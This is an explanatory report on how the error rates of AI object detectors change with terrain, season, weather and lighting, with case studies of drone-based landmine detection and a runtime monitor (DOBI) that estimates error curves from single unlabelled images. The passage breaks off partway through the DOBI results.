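# Managing the risk of AI detection models whose accuracy changes with terrain, season and lighting

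## How changing conditions change a detector's errors

An AI detection model, or detector, is a program that finds chosen kinds of objects in images. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, security services use them to spot drones, and mine-clearance teams use them to search aerial pictures for landmines. Developers train a detector on images in which people have marked the objects by hand, then run it on unmarked images. Outdoors, how often it makes mistakes varies with the ground, season, weather and light, so anyone who relies on it has to manage a changing risk. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten at noon may miss one in three after dark with the same settings, and its output may not show that it has become less accurate.

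### Boxes, scores and the threshold

A detector returns a list of detections for each image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, writes each detection as a triple (b, c, s): a box b around part of the image, a class c such as "person", and a confidence score s, usually between 0 and 1. The raw list is long, and most of its boxes have very low scores. So whoever sets up the system chooses a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

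Counting a detector's errors requires ground truth, the verified facts about what was in the scene. Evaluators compare each box the detector draws with the boxes that mark real objects. They divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. Most evaluators require a ratio of at least 0.5 for a match, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7 for a detector that locates runways for landing aircraft. A real object with no matching detector box is a miss, or false negative, and a detector box that matches no real object is a false alarm, or false positive. The miss rate is the share of real objects missed, and recall is one minus the miss rate.

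Lowering the threshold keeps more of the doubtful boxes. The detector then misses fewer real objects but raises more false alarms on things like bushes and shadows. Raising the threshold does the reverse. The threshold sets the detector's operating point, the balance between the two kinds of error. If the network produces no box for an object, the detector misses it at any threshold.

False alarms and misses rarely do equal harm. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that in a car, a false alarm may cause a needless slowdown, while a missed pedestrian may cause a collision. The paper adds that a miss leaves no trace while the system runs. A false alarm puts a box on the screen, where a person can see it and dismiss it.

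Published test results often leave out the operating point. The usual benchmark score, mean average precision (mAP), summarises a detector over all thresholds, so it does not give the miss rate at the threshold in use. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested detectors that look for drones in thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light. Against water, one detector had an mAP of 0.999 out of 1 but missed 12% of the drones at its threshold of 0.25. Against the sky, its mAP was 0.986 and it missed 22%. The detector had drawn boxes around nearly all the drones and scored those boxes higher than the false ones, but many of them still scored below 0.25.

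A threshold that suits one condition can fail in another. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear-day road images with a miss budget (the highest miss rate the operator will accept) of 20%. At night, the same detector with the same threshold missed 28% to 36% of the objects.

### What light, weather, season and ground do to an image

A detector computes its scores from patterns of brightness, colour and edges, and it learned which patterns matter from its training images. Engineers call it distribution shift when the images a detector processes in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shift. Changes in light, weather or camera alter how things look. A new place also changes the background, the layout of the scene and the size at which objects appear.

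Darkness lowers the contrast between an object and its background. A low sun casts long shadows, which can hide the edge of an object or form dark shapes of their own. Thermal cameras avoid some of these problems but are subject to thermal crossover. About twice a day, as the ground warms and cools, an object and its surroundings can reach the same temperature, and the object fades from the image. In the thermal drone tests, the miss rate was 65% with crossover and 38% without it, although the crossover scenes may also have been harder in other ways.

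Bad weather causes errors mostly by hiding objects from the detector. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) used a game engine to render the same city scenes from the same drone path in clear and bad weather. Heavy and light snow together raised the miss rate by an average of 15.8 percentage points, and fog raised it by 12.7, as objects faded below the detection threshold. False alarms hardly changed, because the weather created few new shapes that the detector could mistake for objects. Falling leaves did add some false alarms, but they had little effect on overall accuracy.

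The effect of season is less predictable. The same researchers filmed drones from two fixed camera positions in summer and winter. Their detector missed fewer drones in winter, when the trees were bare. Its miss rate fell from 31% to 21% at the first position and from 8% to 3% at the second. Snow on the ground can increase errors, however, because it covers the detail that image software relies on. *One year in a forest* (2026), a study of a ground robot in subarctic woodland, found that undisturbed snow in front of the robot looked flat and gave its cameras few features to track.

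The background behind an object also affects how often a detector misses it. The thermal drone detector missed 12% of targets over water, 51% against mountains, 58% against jungle, 64% in front of buildings and 68% in other urban scenes. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in field trials of a system that combines ordinary and infrared cameras. A sky background, even a cloudy one, raised the system's confidence scores. Trees added clutter, and light coming through gaps between the leaves made detection harder still.

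The camera itself can also cause errors. Many thermal cameras automatically adjust their contrast from frame to frame, and in one recording a detector lost a drone just as the contrast changed, although the drone remained visible.

Newer models still lose accuracy when image quality drops. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) used degraded images to test six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever a user names in words. On pixelated images, the largest models in the GLEE family kept about 85% of their accuracy, while YOLO-World models kept between 14% and 27%. Accuracy fell less for larger models and for larger objects. The wording of the request made little difference once the image was poor.

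### Five detectors trained on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy detectors lose in poor conditions when trained only in good ones. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 road images taken on clear days. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on 490 images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The table gives each detector's clear-day mAP and the percentage of it that the detector lost.

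| Detector | mAP on clear days | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. The apparently good results in fog are partly an artefact of averaging, because the mAP here is a mean over four classes. YOLO11m's score on people fell by 10% in fog, but its scores on trucks and buses rose, and the fog images contained only 23 buses. Its miss rate for people was 45% on clear days, 55% in fog and 64% at night. Its miss rate for cars rose by fewer percentage points, from 24% on clear days to 40% at night.

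Some of these figures come from small samples. The night images contained 22 trucks, so a recall of 23% means the detector found five. The study also does not state the threshold it used to calculate recall, so its recall figures are a better guide to the direction of change than to the miss rate an operator would see.

A larger doubt is whether the weather caused the losses. The clear images came from one dataset, BDD100K, and the bad-weather images from another, ACDC, which used different cameras and roads, so the losses reflect those and any other differences as well as the weather. In the rendered drone scenes, only the weather changes, and fog clearly made detection worse, but those were simulations with small flying targets. Neither result gives an operator a general figure for the effect of fog. The night result is easier to believe because the losses are so large and because Taylor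 and colleagues also found more misses at night within BDD100K.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

Whether an operator can tell from falling confidence scores that conditions have worsened depends first on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often detections are correct. In a well-calibrated detector, about 80% of the detections that score 0.8 are correct. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated detector. They sorted detections into bins by score, found the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct detections, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more detections. DETR's error rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in every condition.

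The YOLO result is an average over detections, so it leaves out the objects the model missed. At night YOLO11m had a calibration error of 0.014, slightly better than by day, but it missed almost two thirds of the people. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for detectors that use laser scans, notes more generally that a miss may leave no candidate box, and therefore no score to inspect.

Wrong detections can score high as well. One reason lies in how many networks produce their scores. The last step, called softmax, turns the raw value x for each class into a share of the total:

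share of class i = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The confidence shares must add up to 1 over the classes in the training set, even when the image shows none of them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a test in which a network trained to read handwritten digits was given 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network named a digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1. The test shows that a network can be highly confident in a wrong answer, but it doesn't give a rate for detectors outdoors, because this network only sorted whole images into classes and switching from digits to clothing is a cruder change than switching from daylight to dusk.

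Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores after training so that they match observed accuracy. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, report that standard corrections work for 3D detectors in familiar conditions but fail to adapt when conditions shift. Engineers can also discard the least confident predictions, but in tests of satellite-image models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that dropping the least confident 10% helped less and less as the images got worse, until it did not help at all. For the most overconfident models, it made the remaining predictions less accurate.

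### Risk, and what an average hides

The risk from a detector combines the chance of an error, the consequence of that error, and how often the condition that produces it occurs. For misses, one can write it as a sum over conditions:

risk = Σ (share of objects met in the condition × miss rate in it × cost of a miss in it)

False alarms add a sum of their own.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of objects by day and 30% at dusk (these numbers are invented). If it encounters 800 objects by day and 200 at dusk, it misses 40 by day and 60 at dusk, for an overall miss rate of 10%. An operator who allows a miss rate of up to 10% would accept this detector, although its miss rate at dusk is three times that limit and 60% of its misses happen then. If misses at dusk are also more dangerous, because people see less well then too, dusk accounts for even more of the risk.

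The overall miss rate can also change when the detector's miss rate in each condition stays the same. If the days shorten until 40% of the objects come at dusk, the overall miss rate rises to 15%, with both underlying rates unchanged. Results on real benchmarks also depend on the mix of conditions. The thermal drone detector missed 54% overall, but its miss rate ranged from 12% over water to 68% in urban scenes, so a different mix of test scenes would have changed the overall figure. Jungle scenes, for example, made up 4% of its training images but 19% of its test images.

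### Three questions for a monitor

A detector's error rates under each condition are harder to measure during use than beforehand, because ground truth is then usually missing. Cheng and colleagues list the possible errors: the detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or assign the wrong class or size. None of these can be observed directly while the system runs, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that runs beside the detector and signals when the detector's output should not be trusted. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement with a second sensor, an object that vanishes between one frame and the next, or unusual activity inside the network. It also has to be fast, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the second that a slow monitor might need.

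*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) distinguishes three questions that a monitor can answer: whether an input is unusual, whether a prediction is reliable, and what error rates the detector has under current conditions.

Dario and colleagues built a simple monitor to flag unusual input. It measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and a statistic of its disorder, and flags the image if any of these is at an extreme of the range found in the training images. A related check compares the situation with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work safely. The ODD for their runway detector included clear daylight and no fog or rain, but this check could cover only the aircraft's position and attitude because the images came with no record of the weather. An ODD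 is of limited use at run time if nothing on board measures the conditions it specifies. Unusual input is also, as they note, only a rough proxy for error. A detector may fail on an ordinary image even if it copes well with a strange one.

Some monitors address errors more directly by estimating whether a prediction is reliable. They examine the detector's scores or the network's internal values and try to identify the boxes, or whole images, where the detector is likely to be wrong. A monitor that checks only the boxes it receives cannot catch objects the detector missed.

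Error rates describe a detector's performance under a given condition, not on a single image. For example, in a certain light and at a certain threshold, a detector might miss about 30% of people and raise two false alarms per image. An operator can't tell from these rates which people the detector will miss, but needs them to compare the detector with a miss budget or to judge whether another threshold would do better.

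The operator has four tasks. The first is to estimate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for each condition the system will meet, treating dusk separately from day, for example. The second is to set a threshold that keeps misses within the allowed limit in each condition without causing too many false alarms. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, can provide a guarantee for this choice. The third is to have a fallback ready for when the detector's output is not good enough, such as slowing down, handing over to a person or searching by other means. Developers may set out the evidence for these arrangements in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The fourth is to check accuracy in service by going back to a sample of the scenes, establishing what was really there and counting the errors. The sample must include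 places where the detector reported nothing.

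## Finding landmines from drones in winter and early summer

To estimate a detector's miss rate in each condition, someone has to fly it over objects in known positions and count the ones it misses. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) came close to doing this for landmines in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*. They laid 21 inert mines on the ground at a site in Leavenworth, Kansas, and filmed them from a drone in January and May. Accuracy varied greatly with drone height, season and mine size. Operators can't take miss rates directly from the results, because most of the scores are mAP and all of them come from one site.

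### The Kansas flights

Twelve of the mines were anti-tank (ten plastic, two metal) and the other nine were anti-personnel (six plastic, three metal). Anti-tank mines are three to six times larger than anti-personnel mines. The drone carried a colour camera and a thermal camera. In each month it flew shortly after sunrise, at noon and shortly before sunset, and the test images come from heights of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. After the flights, software laid each thermal frame over the matching colour frame at strengths from 0% (plain colour) to 100% (pure thermal), in steps of 10%.

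*AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025) describes the resulting public dataset of 12,078 images, 10,758 for training and 1,320 for testing. Every scene appears at all 11 blends, so there are only 978 distinct training scenes and 120 distinct test scenes. The test set has five scenes for each height in each of the six sessions. The training scenes are less evenly spread, and only 158 of them (16.2%) were from January.

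The researchers trained three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, on nine sets of images: one for each session, one for each month and one with all the images. They ran all 27 detectors on every test image.

### Why a mine's heat contrast comes and goes

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which a surface both emits and reflects. *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor* adds the two parts for the object and for its background. The contrast in the image depends on the difference:

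contrast = (emitted + reflected by the mine) − (emitted + reflected by the soil)

The emitted part grows with temperature. A mine and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates, so the mine may look brighter than the soil at one hour and darker at another. The thermal crossover described earlier comes between the two and can happen at any hour if the temperatures match.

The season changes the timing and size of the contrast. In the January sessions, the ground warmed from −10.9 °C after sunrise to 8.5 °C at noon, and in May from 21.4 °C to 33.5 °C. The background also differs between frozen soil with dormant plants and warm soil with growing grass. A time of day that works well in May may therefore work poorly in January.

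Material matters too. Gallagher and colleagues explain that plastic conducts heat poorly, so a plastic mine stays out of step with the soil for longer, while a metal one soon reaches the soil's temperature. (Elsewhere in the paper they call plastic a good conductor, which it is not.)

Researchers using thermal cameras usually choose a favourable time of day. The PFM-1, or butterfly mine, is a small plastic mine that aircraft and artillery scatter over wide areas. *Review of approaches to the use of unmanned aerial vehicles* reports that the mine's body and wing heat up quickly in early direct sunlight, and that one team used this to find every PFM-1 in a test field from a height of 10 metres. Butt, Naveed and Javed (2024), in *UAV-based detection of landmines using infrared thermography*, got their best accuracy, nearly 88%, in the evening. These results are for favourable times of day, but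 the Kansas flights also covered unfavourable ones.

### Three scores for one detector

YOLOv11 did best of the three YOLO versions, with an overall mAP of 86.8%. The same paper reports scores of 64.2% and 41.8% for YOLOv11.

The 86.8% is an average over the nine training sets and all the test images, from detectors that trained for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. The 64.2% comes from a separate comparison with three other kinds of detector. The researchers stopped all four after 15 epochs because RF-DETR took 12 hours to get that far. RF-DETR scored 69.2%, Faster R-CNN 67.6% and RetinaNet 50.2%.

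Shorter training can't fully explain YOLOv11's lower overall score. The briefly trained YOLOv11 scored higher on each of the four mine types than the 50-epoch versions did on average. On plastic anti-tank mines, for example, it scored 89.5% against their 70.3%. It also had the full training set, which most of the 50-epoch versions lacked. Yet its overall score was more than 20 points lower, so the researchers must have calculated the two overall scores differently.

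The 41.8% is the plain average of the 50-epoch scores for the four mine types. The highest of those scores was 70.3%, so the 86.8% can't be their average. It appears to be an average of scores calculated for each image. Below, "image average" means a score of that kind and "type average" means one like the 41.8%, and neither is the share of mines found.

### Height, mine type, season and blend

Anti-tank mines scored 61.9% and anti-personnel mines 19.2%. Size is the most likely reason for the difference, since a small mine covers few pixels, and even fewer as the drone climbs. The table gives mAP by mine type and height, averaged over the YOLO detectors and all 11 blends.

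| Mine type | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank, plastic | 89.1% | 72.3% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Anti-tank, metal | 86.5% | 54.3% | 43.0% | 40.5% |
| Anti-personnel, plastic | 44.7% | 17.3% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Anti-personnel, metal | 40.0% | 17.3% | 14.6% | 4.3% |

Recall fell from 76.6% at 5 metres to 41.3% at 20 metres. The miss rate therefore rose by 35 percentage points, from 23.4% to 58.7%, while the image average fell by only 23 points.

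January scored better than May at all three times of day, although it supplied so little of the training data.

| Session | Ground temperature | Light (lux) | Training scenes | Type average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, after sunrise | −10.9 °C | 3,716 | 55 | 47.6% |
| January, noon | 8.5 °C | 36,300 | 63 | 46.7% |
| January, before sunset | 2.8 °C | 5,498 | 40 | 50.8% |
| May, after sunrise | 21.4 °C | 11,500 | 215 | 36.1% |
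| May, noon | 33.5 °C | 83,600 | 334 | 29.3% |
| May, before sunset | 34.4 °C | 31,300 | 271 | 35.4% |

Noon in May was the worst session, with a miss rate of 59%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the higher flights. At 5 metres the image average was 95.0%, almost the same as at noon in January, but at 20 metres it was 45.5%. An operator who has to fly at noon in early summer could recover much of that accuracy by flying low, but would cover less ground.

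Gallagher and colleagues blame thermal crossover for the poor result at noon in May, but the results for the blends make that less certain because the thermal camera contributed very little. The type average was 51.1% with plain colour, 51.2% with 10% thermal, 43.0% with an even blend and 14.5% with pure thermal. In the 15-epoch comparison, YOLOv11 and RF-DETR did best with no thermal at all. A detector that relies on the colour image should not suffer much from crossover. However, the session scores average all the blends equally, and the thermal-heavy ones, which nobody would choose to fly with, may have pulled the May figure down. Taller plants or harsh light could also explain it. The researchers don't report a score for plain colour at noon in May, which would help to settle the matter.

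The equal weighting also lowers the figures for each height. At 20 metres, the image average was 71.5% across all blends but 88.3% for the best one.

The late-afternoon session in January was the best for the 27 YOLO detectors but the worst for all four detectors in the 15-epoch comparison, where YOLOv11 did far worse than it had on January mornings. The researchers attribute that drop to crossover and long shadows, but they don't explain why the 27 detectors did so well in the same session. Because the results conflict and the session has only 20 test scenes, an operator would do better to treat accuracy at that time as unknown.

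### Training on both seasons

Pooling the data from January and May gave the best results, although Gallagher and colleagues had expected detectors trained for one season to do best in it. YOLOv11 trained on the pooled data reached an image average of 96.5% and a recall of 84.5%. The abstract reports a gain of 1.8% to 9.6% from pooled training, but the discussion gives 92.4% for training on May alone and 84.6% for January alone, which would make the gains 4.1 and 11.9 points.

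Part of the gain over January must come from quantity, since the pooled set is six times larger. The comparison with May is more informative because the May set already held 84% of the pooled images, yet adding 158 winter scenes still improved the score. Half of the test scenes came from January, and a detector trained only on May images had no training examples from that season. The lesson for operators is to collect some images in every season the system will work in, even if one season supplies most of them.

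### New ground, new light and new cameras

All the Kansas test scenes show the same 21 mines at the same site as the training scenes. The soil and vegetation there vary little, the weather was generally clear, and every mine lay on the surface. The mines also lacked explosive filling, which might change how they hold heat. The trial therefore measures the effect of season and hour at the training site, but gives no estimate of how well the detector would work elsewhere.

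*Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin, 2026) describes YOLOv11 detectors trained at Binghamton University in New York State to find PFM-1 "butterfly" mines. According to a summary by the security company Red Sky Alliance, the training set had more than 5,800 images of an inert mine on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and plant litter. The researchers took these images with several drones and phones, in different light and seasons. They then collected a separate set of images at new locations with new cameras, using the inert mine and 3D-printed copies.

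*AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports results for two detectors. One was trained only on the mine. The other was also trained on everyday objects from COCO, a public dataset, so that it could tell mines from clutter. The mine-only detector missed 7% of the mines in images from the original collection and 76% in the new images. The miss rate of the detector trained with COCO rose from 15% to 86%.

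The mine-only detector's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, rose from 57% to 74%. Raising the confidence threshold tends to have the same effect, so the new conditions may have lowered the scores of real mines until few reached the threshold. If so, a lower threshold would recover some of them, but the recall figures don't show how many. The place, light, camera and printed copies all changed together, so it is also unclear which of them caused most of the drop in recall.

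Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, ran a larger test of the same kind at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). They trained 35 detectors on ground-level images of PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines in Italy and tested them in Italy and the United States. For each detector, they chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the Italian images, then used the same threshold on the American images, as an operator would when tuning a detector at home and taking it abroad. These are the miss rates for four of the detectors.

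| Detector | Missed in Italy | Missed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 15% | 60% |
| YOLO26-S | 19% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 25% | 40% |
| RF-DETR-L | 20% | 33% |

YOLOv12-S had the highest mAP of the 35 models in Italy. An operator who picked it for that reason would have missed almost twice as many mines in the United States as one who picked RF-DETR-L. Larger versions of the same detector were not reliably better. RF-DETR-L processes only 22 images a second, compared with about 400 for YOLOv12-S, but this may not matter much for a survey that people review afterwards.

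Lekhak and colleagues also found that labeling errors can be mistaken for distribution shift. In the original release of this dataset, the American images had the class numbers of the two mines swapped. Five YOLOv8 detectors averaged an mAP of 10.5% against those labels. Correcting the labels raised the average to 38.2%, with no change to the detectors.

### Uncertainty estimates for operators

An operator on new ground would benefit from a warning about individual doubtful results. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, tried to produce one. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its internal weights. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible values for each, so it can express doubt about what it has learned, but it takes far more computing. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap approximation.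 Dropout means switching off some of the network's units at random, which engineers normally do only during training. The RIT researchers left it on, ran each image through the network 100 times and compared the outputs:

uncertainty = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here N is the number of runs, fᵢ is the output of run i and f̄ is the average output, which serves as the prediction. If the runs give similar outputs, the uncertainty is low.

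The network sorted simulated pictures into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and classified all the clean test images correctly. The researchers then altered a picture of a grenade in ways a person wouldn't notice. After one alteration, the network classified it as a landmine and the uncertainty rose from 0.222 to 2.454, a clear warning. After a milder alteration of another kind, it classified the grenade as a projectile with an uncertainty of only 0.278. A noisy picture that it classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, so any cut-off low enough to reject the projectile answer would also have rejected this correct one.

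Lekhak and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and leave the choice of cut-offs to later work with real images. According to RIT's *Advancing Operational Landmine Detection Through UAV-Based Multi-Sensor Sensing and Artificial Intelligence*, the wider aim is to help operators tell reliable detections from uncertain ones. Like any monitor that checks only reported objects, this network would not warn operators about a missed mine, so they still need miss rates measured in advance.

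### A table of miss rates, with gaps

An operator can start a table of expected miss rates by subtracting each published recall figure from 1 and noting the conditions under which it was measured. Scores reported only as mAP can't be included, because a miss rate can't be calculated from mAP alone.

| Condition | Miss rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known site, 5 m, both seasons | 23% | Kansas, average of 27 detectors and all blends |
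| Known site, 20 m, both seasons | 59% | Kansas, same average |
| Known site, noon in May, all heights | 59% | Kansas, same average |
| Known site, all sessions, best training set | 16% | Kansas, YOLOv11 |
| Butterfly mines, new places and cameras | 76–86% | Binghamton, two detectors |
| Two mine types, new country | 33–82% | Italy to United States, 35 detectors |
| Anti-personnel mines by height or season | empty | Kansas, mAP only |
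| Rain, wet soil or heavy cloud | empty | no flights in Kansas |
| Tall vegetation or leaf cover | empty | no separate figure |
| Buried mines | empty | none in Kansas |

Among the surface mines, the gap for anti-personnel mines matters most, because they are the hardest to detect and, as Gallagher and colleagues note, cause most civilian casualties. *MineInsight* (2025) offers images of 15 mine types among leaves and plants of different heights, which could be used to test detection in vegetation. The table also lacks a column for false alarms. Lekhak and colleagues recommend estimating how many to expect per surveyed area before field use, since people have to check each one.

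Buried mines are harder to detect. *Dataset of thermographic images for the detection of buried landmines* draws on flights made only between 17:00 and 18:00, on clear days at 26 to 30 °C. *Optimizing Detection Reliability in Safety-Critical Computer Vision* records that the mines lay no deeper than 10 cm in a single soil. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* (2024), Russell Gasser, a consultant on mine clearance, accepts that drones with AI can find a few types of visible mine more than 95% of the time, but he calls getting from there to near-perfect detection of buried and unknown types "a monumental task".

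Other search methods are the natural fallback where a cell is empty, but they also miss buried items. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compared nine kinds of sensor over a test field. Handheld electromagnetic detectors and magnetometers found less than 10% of the plastic items below ground. Ground-penetrating radar found 55.6% from a cart and 18.2% from a drone.

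Filling a cell takes more mines than the Kansas test scenes contain. Suppose a detector finds all n mines in a test. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate p is then below the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To show a miss rate below 5%, the detector has to find 59 mines out of 59. The Kansas test scenes include 120 sightings of metal anti-personnel mines, excluding repeated blends, or about five for each combination of session and height. Finding five out of five would only show that the miss rate is below 45%. These figures also assume that the sightings are independent, but repeated pictures of the same three mines provide less evidence than pictures of different ones.

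The plastic for a printed PFM-1 replica costs about a dollar, so a survey team arriving in a new area could lay out several dozen replicas on safe ground nearby, fly over them at the height and time of day planned for the survey, and count how many the detector misses. The Binghamton detector was slightly better at finding replicas than the real inert mine, so this test may underestimate how often it misses real mines.

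## Estimating a detector's error rates from one unlabelled image

Laying out replica mines gives an operator a miss rate for one place and one day, and the test must be repeated when the light or the ground changes. It would take less work to estimate the error rates from the images the detector is already processing, without anyone checking what they contain. Becker and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, propose a method called Detector Operating Behavior Inference (DOBI), which does this from a single image. In their tests, DOBI predicted error rates much better than a fixed average did. However, acting on the predictions improved the detector's results only slightly, and most of the test conditions were synthetic.

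### Earlier estimates without labels

Most early work on this problem dealt with classifiers, which assign each whole image to a class. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, named the task AutoEval. They made many copies of a labelled image set and altered the backgrounds, rotation and colours. The labels still applied, so they could calculate the classifier's accuracy on each copy. They trained a model to predict that accuracy from statistics of the classifier's internal features across the whole set. A classifier trained on handwritten digits correctly classified 25.5% of a set of photographed house numbers, and the model predicted 27.5% without using the set's labels.

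*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's error rate on new, unlabelled images using only its confidence scores for them. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of familiar images, ATC finds the score that 10% of those images fall below. The share of new images below the same score is the estimated error rate.

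The same paper proves that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose a brown disc in the grass is usually a mine in one region and usually a jar lid in another. Images from the two regions may look the same even though the detector's error rates differ, and no one can tell from unlabelled images alone which region they come from. Every estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

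Detectors are harder to assess because they also have to locate objects. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) predicts a detector's mAP from how much its boxes move when some of its features are randomly switched off. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares the boxes a detector reports with the overlapping candidates it discarded. Its mAP estimates for sets of 250 images were typically off by 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.2 and 6.6 for an adapted version of ATC. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a detector draws its boxes in the same places on altered versions of an image.

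Each of these methods produces a single score, not the miss rate at a particular threshold.

### How DOBI works

DOBI predicts recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold. Becker and colleagues built it in four steps and used it in a fifth step.

1. They took labelled photographs of people from the COCO dataset and degraded them in 17 known ways, including noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and pixelation. Each degradation came in three strengths, so with the original there were 52 versions of every photograph. The people stayed in the same places, so the labels remained valid.
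2. They ran an unchanged detector, the small YOLOv10-Nano, on every version and kept all boxes that scored at least 0.001.
3. They grouped the results into 18 conditions: clean images and the 17 kinds of degradation. For each condition, they moved the threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded the recall, the precision and the number of false alarms per image at each setting.
4. They trained a small network, the monitor, to predict those curves from the detector's internal features on one image.
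5. In use, the monitor receives the features of an unlabelled image and outputs a set of curves. Software then picks a threshold by whatever rule the operator prefers, such as the highest recall that keeps false alarms below a limit.

The monitor needs little extra compute because it uses features the detector has already computed. It predicts values at 16 thresholds and joins them with a smooth curve. Its design keeps predicted recall and false alarms from rising with the threshold, since the true values can't. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold rises, so the design lets predicted precision do either.

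Each monitor is specific to one detector. If engineers retrain the detector, its error curves change, and they have to repeat the measurements and train a new monitor.

### Why the monitor predicts the curve of a condition

In a photograph of two people, a detector's recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so measuring how often it misses people in that kind of light takes many images. DOBI therefore gives every image from a condition the same target, which is the curves for the whole condition. The single image only has to provide evidence about which condition it came from. Monitors that try to predict individual misses, covered in the next section, have a different target.

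When an image fits several conditions, the best prediction is an average of their curves, weighted by how probable each condition is:

predicted curve(τ) = Σ_w p(w | image) × curve_w(τ)

Here τ is the threshold, w is a condition and p(w | image) is the probability of that condition given the detector's features. Training pushes the monitor's output towards this average, although the monitor never calculates these probabilities separately. The result is the average curve over all conditions if the features contain no information about the condition, and that condition's own curve if they identify it with certainty.

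This is why confusing two conditions does little harm when the detector's recall is similar in both. Suppose the monitor can't distinguish fog from frost, and that at the current threshold the detector finds 60% of people in fog and 62% in frost (these numbers are invented). The monitor predicts about 61%, which is close enough in either case. If recall were 80% in one condition and 30% in the other, the monitor would predict 55%, which is wrong by 25 points in either case.

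Becker and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to name the condition of each image. It was right for only 76% of the test images. When it was wrong, the curves of the condition it chose were off by an average of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.182 for a wrong condition picked at random. It therefore mostly confused conditions with fairly similar curves.

### The test on 18 conditions

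The test used 85,800 versions of 1,650 other photographs. As a baseline, Becker and colleagues averaged the curves of all 18 conditions and used the result as the prediction for every image. The average gap between predicted and actual precision-recall curves was 0.128 for this baseline and 0.054 for DOBI. For curves of recall against false alarms per image, the average gap was 0.129 for the baseline and 0.034 for DOBI.

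Most of DOBI's improvement over the baseline came from the internal features. A monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores had an average error of 0.109 over three kinds of curve, compared with 0.121 for the baseline and 0.044 for DOBI.

Averaging the monitor's predictions over 32 images from one condition reduced the precision-recall error from 0.053 to 0.044, and using all the images barely reduced it further. The monitor was worse than the baseline in four of the 18 conditions: low contrast, motion blur, snow and speckle noise.

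Becker and colleagues then used the predicted curves to set a threshold for each image. They chose the threshold with the highest predicted F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

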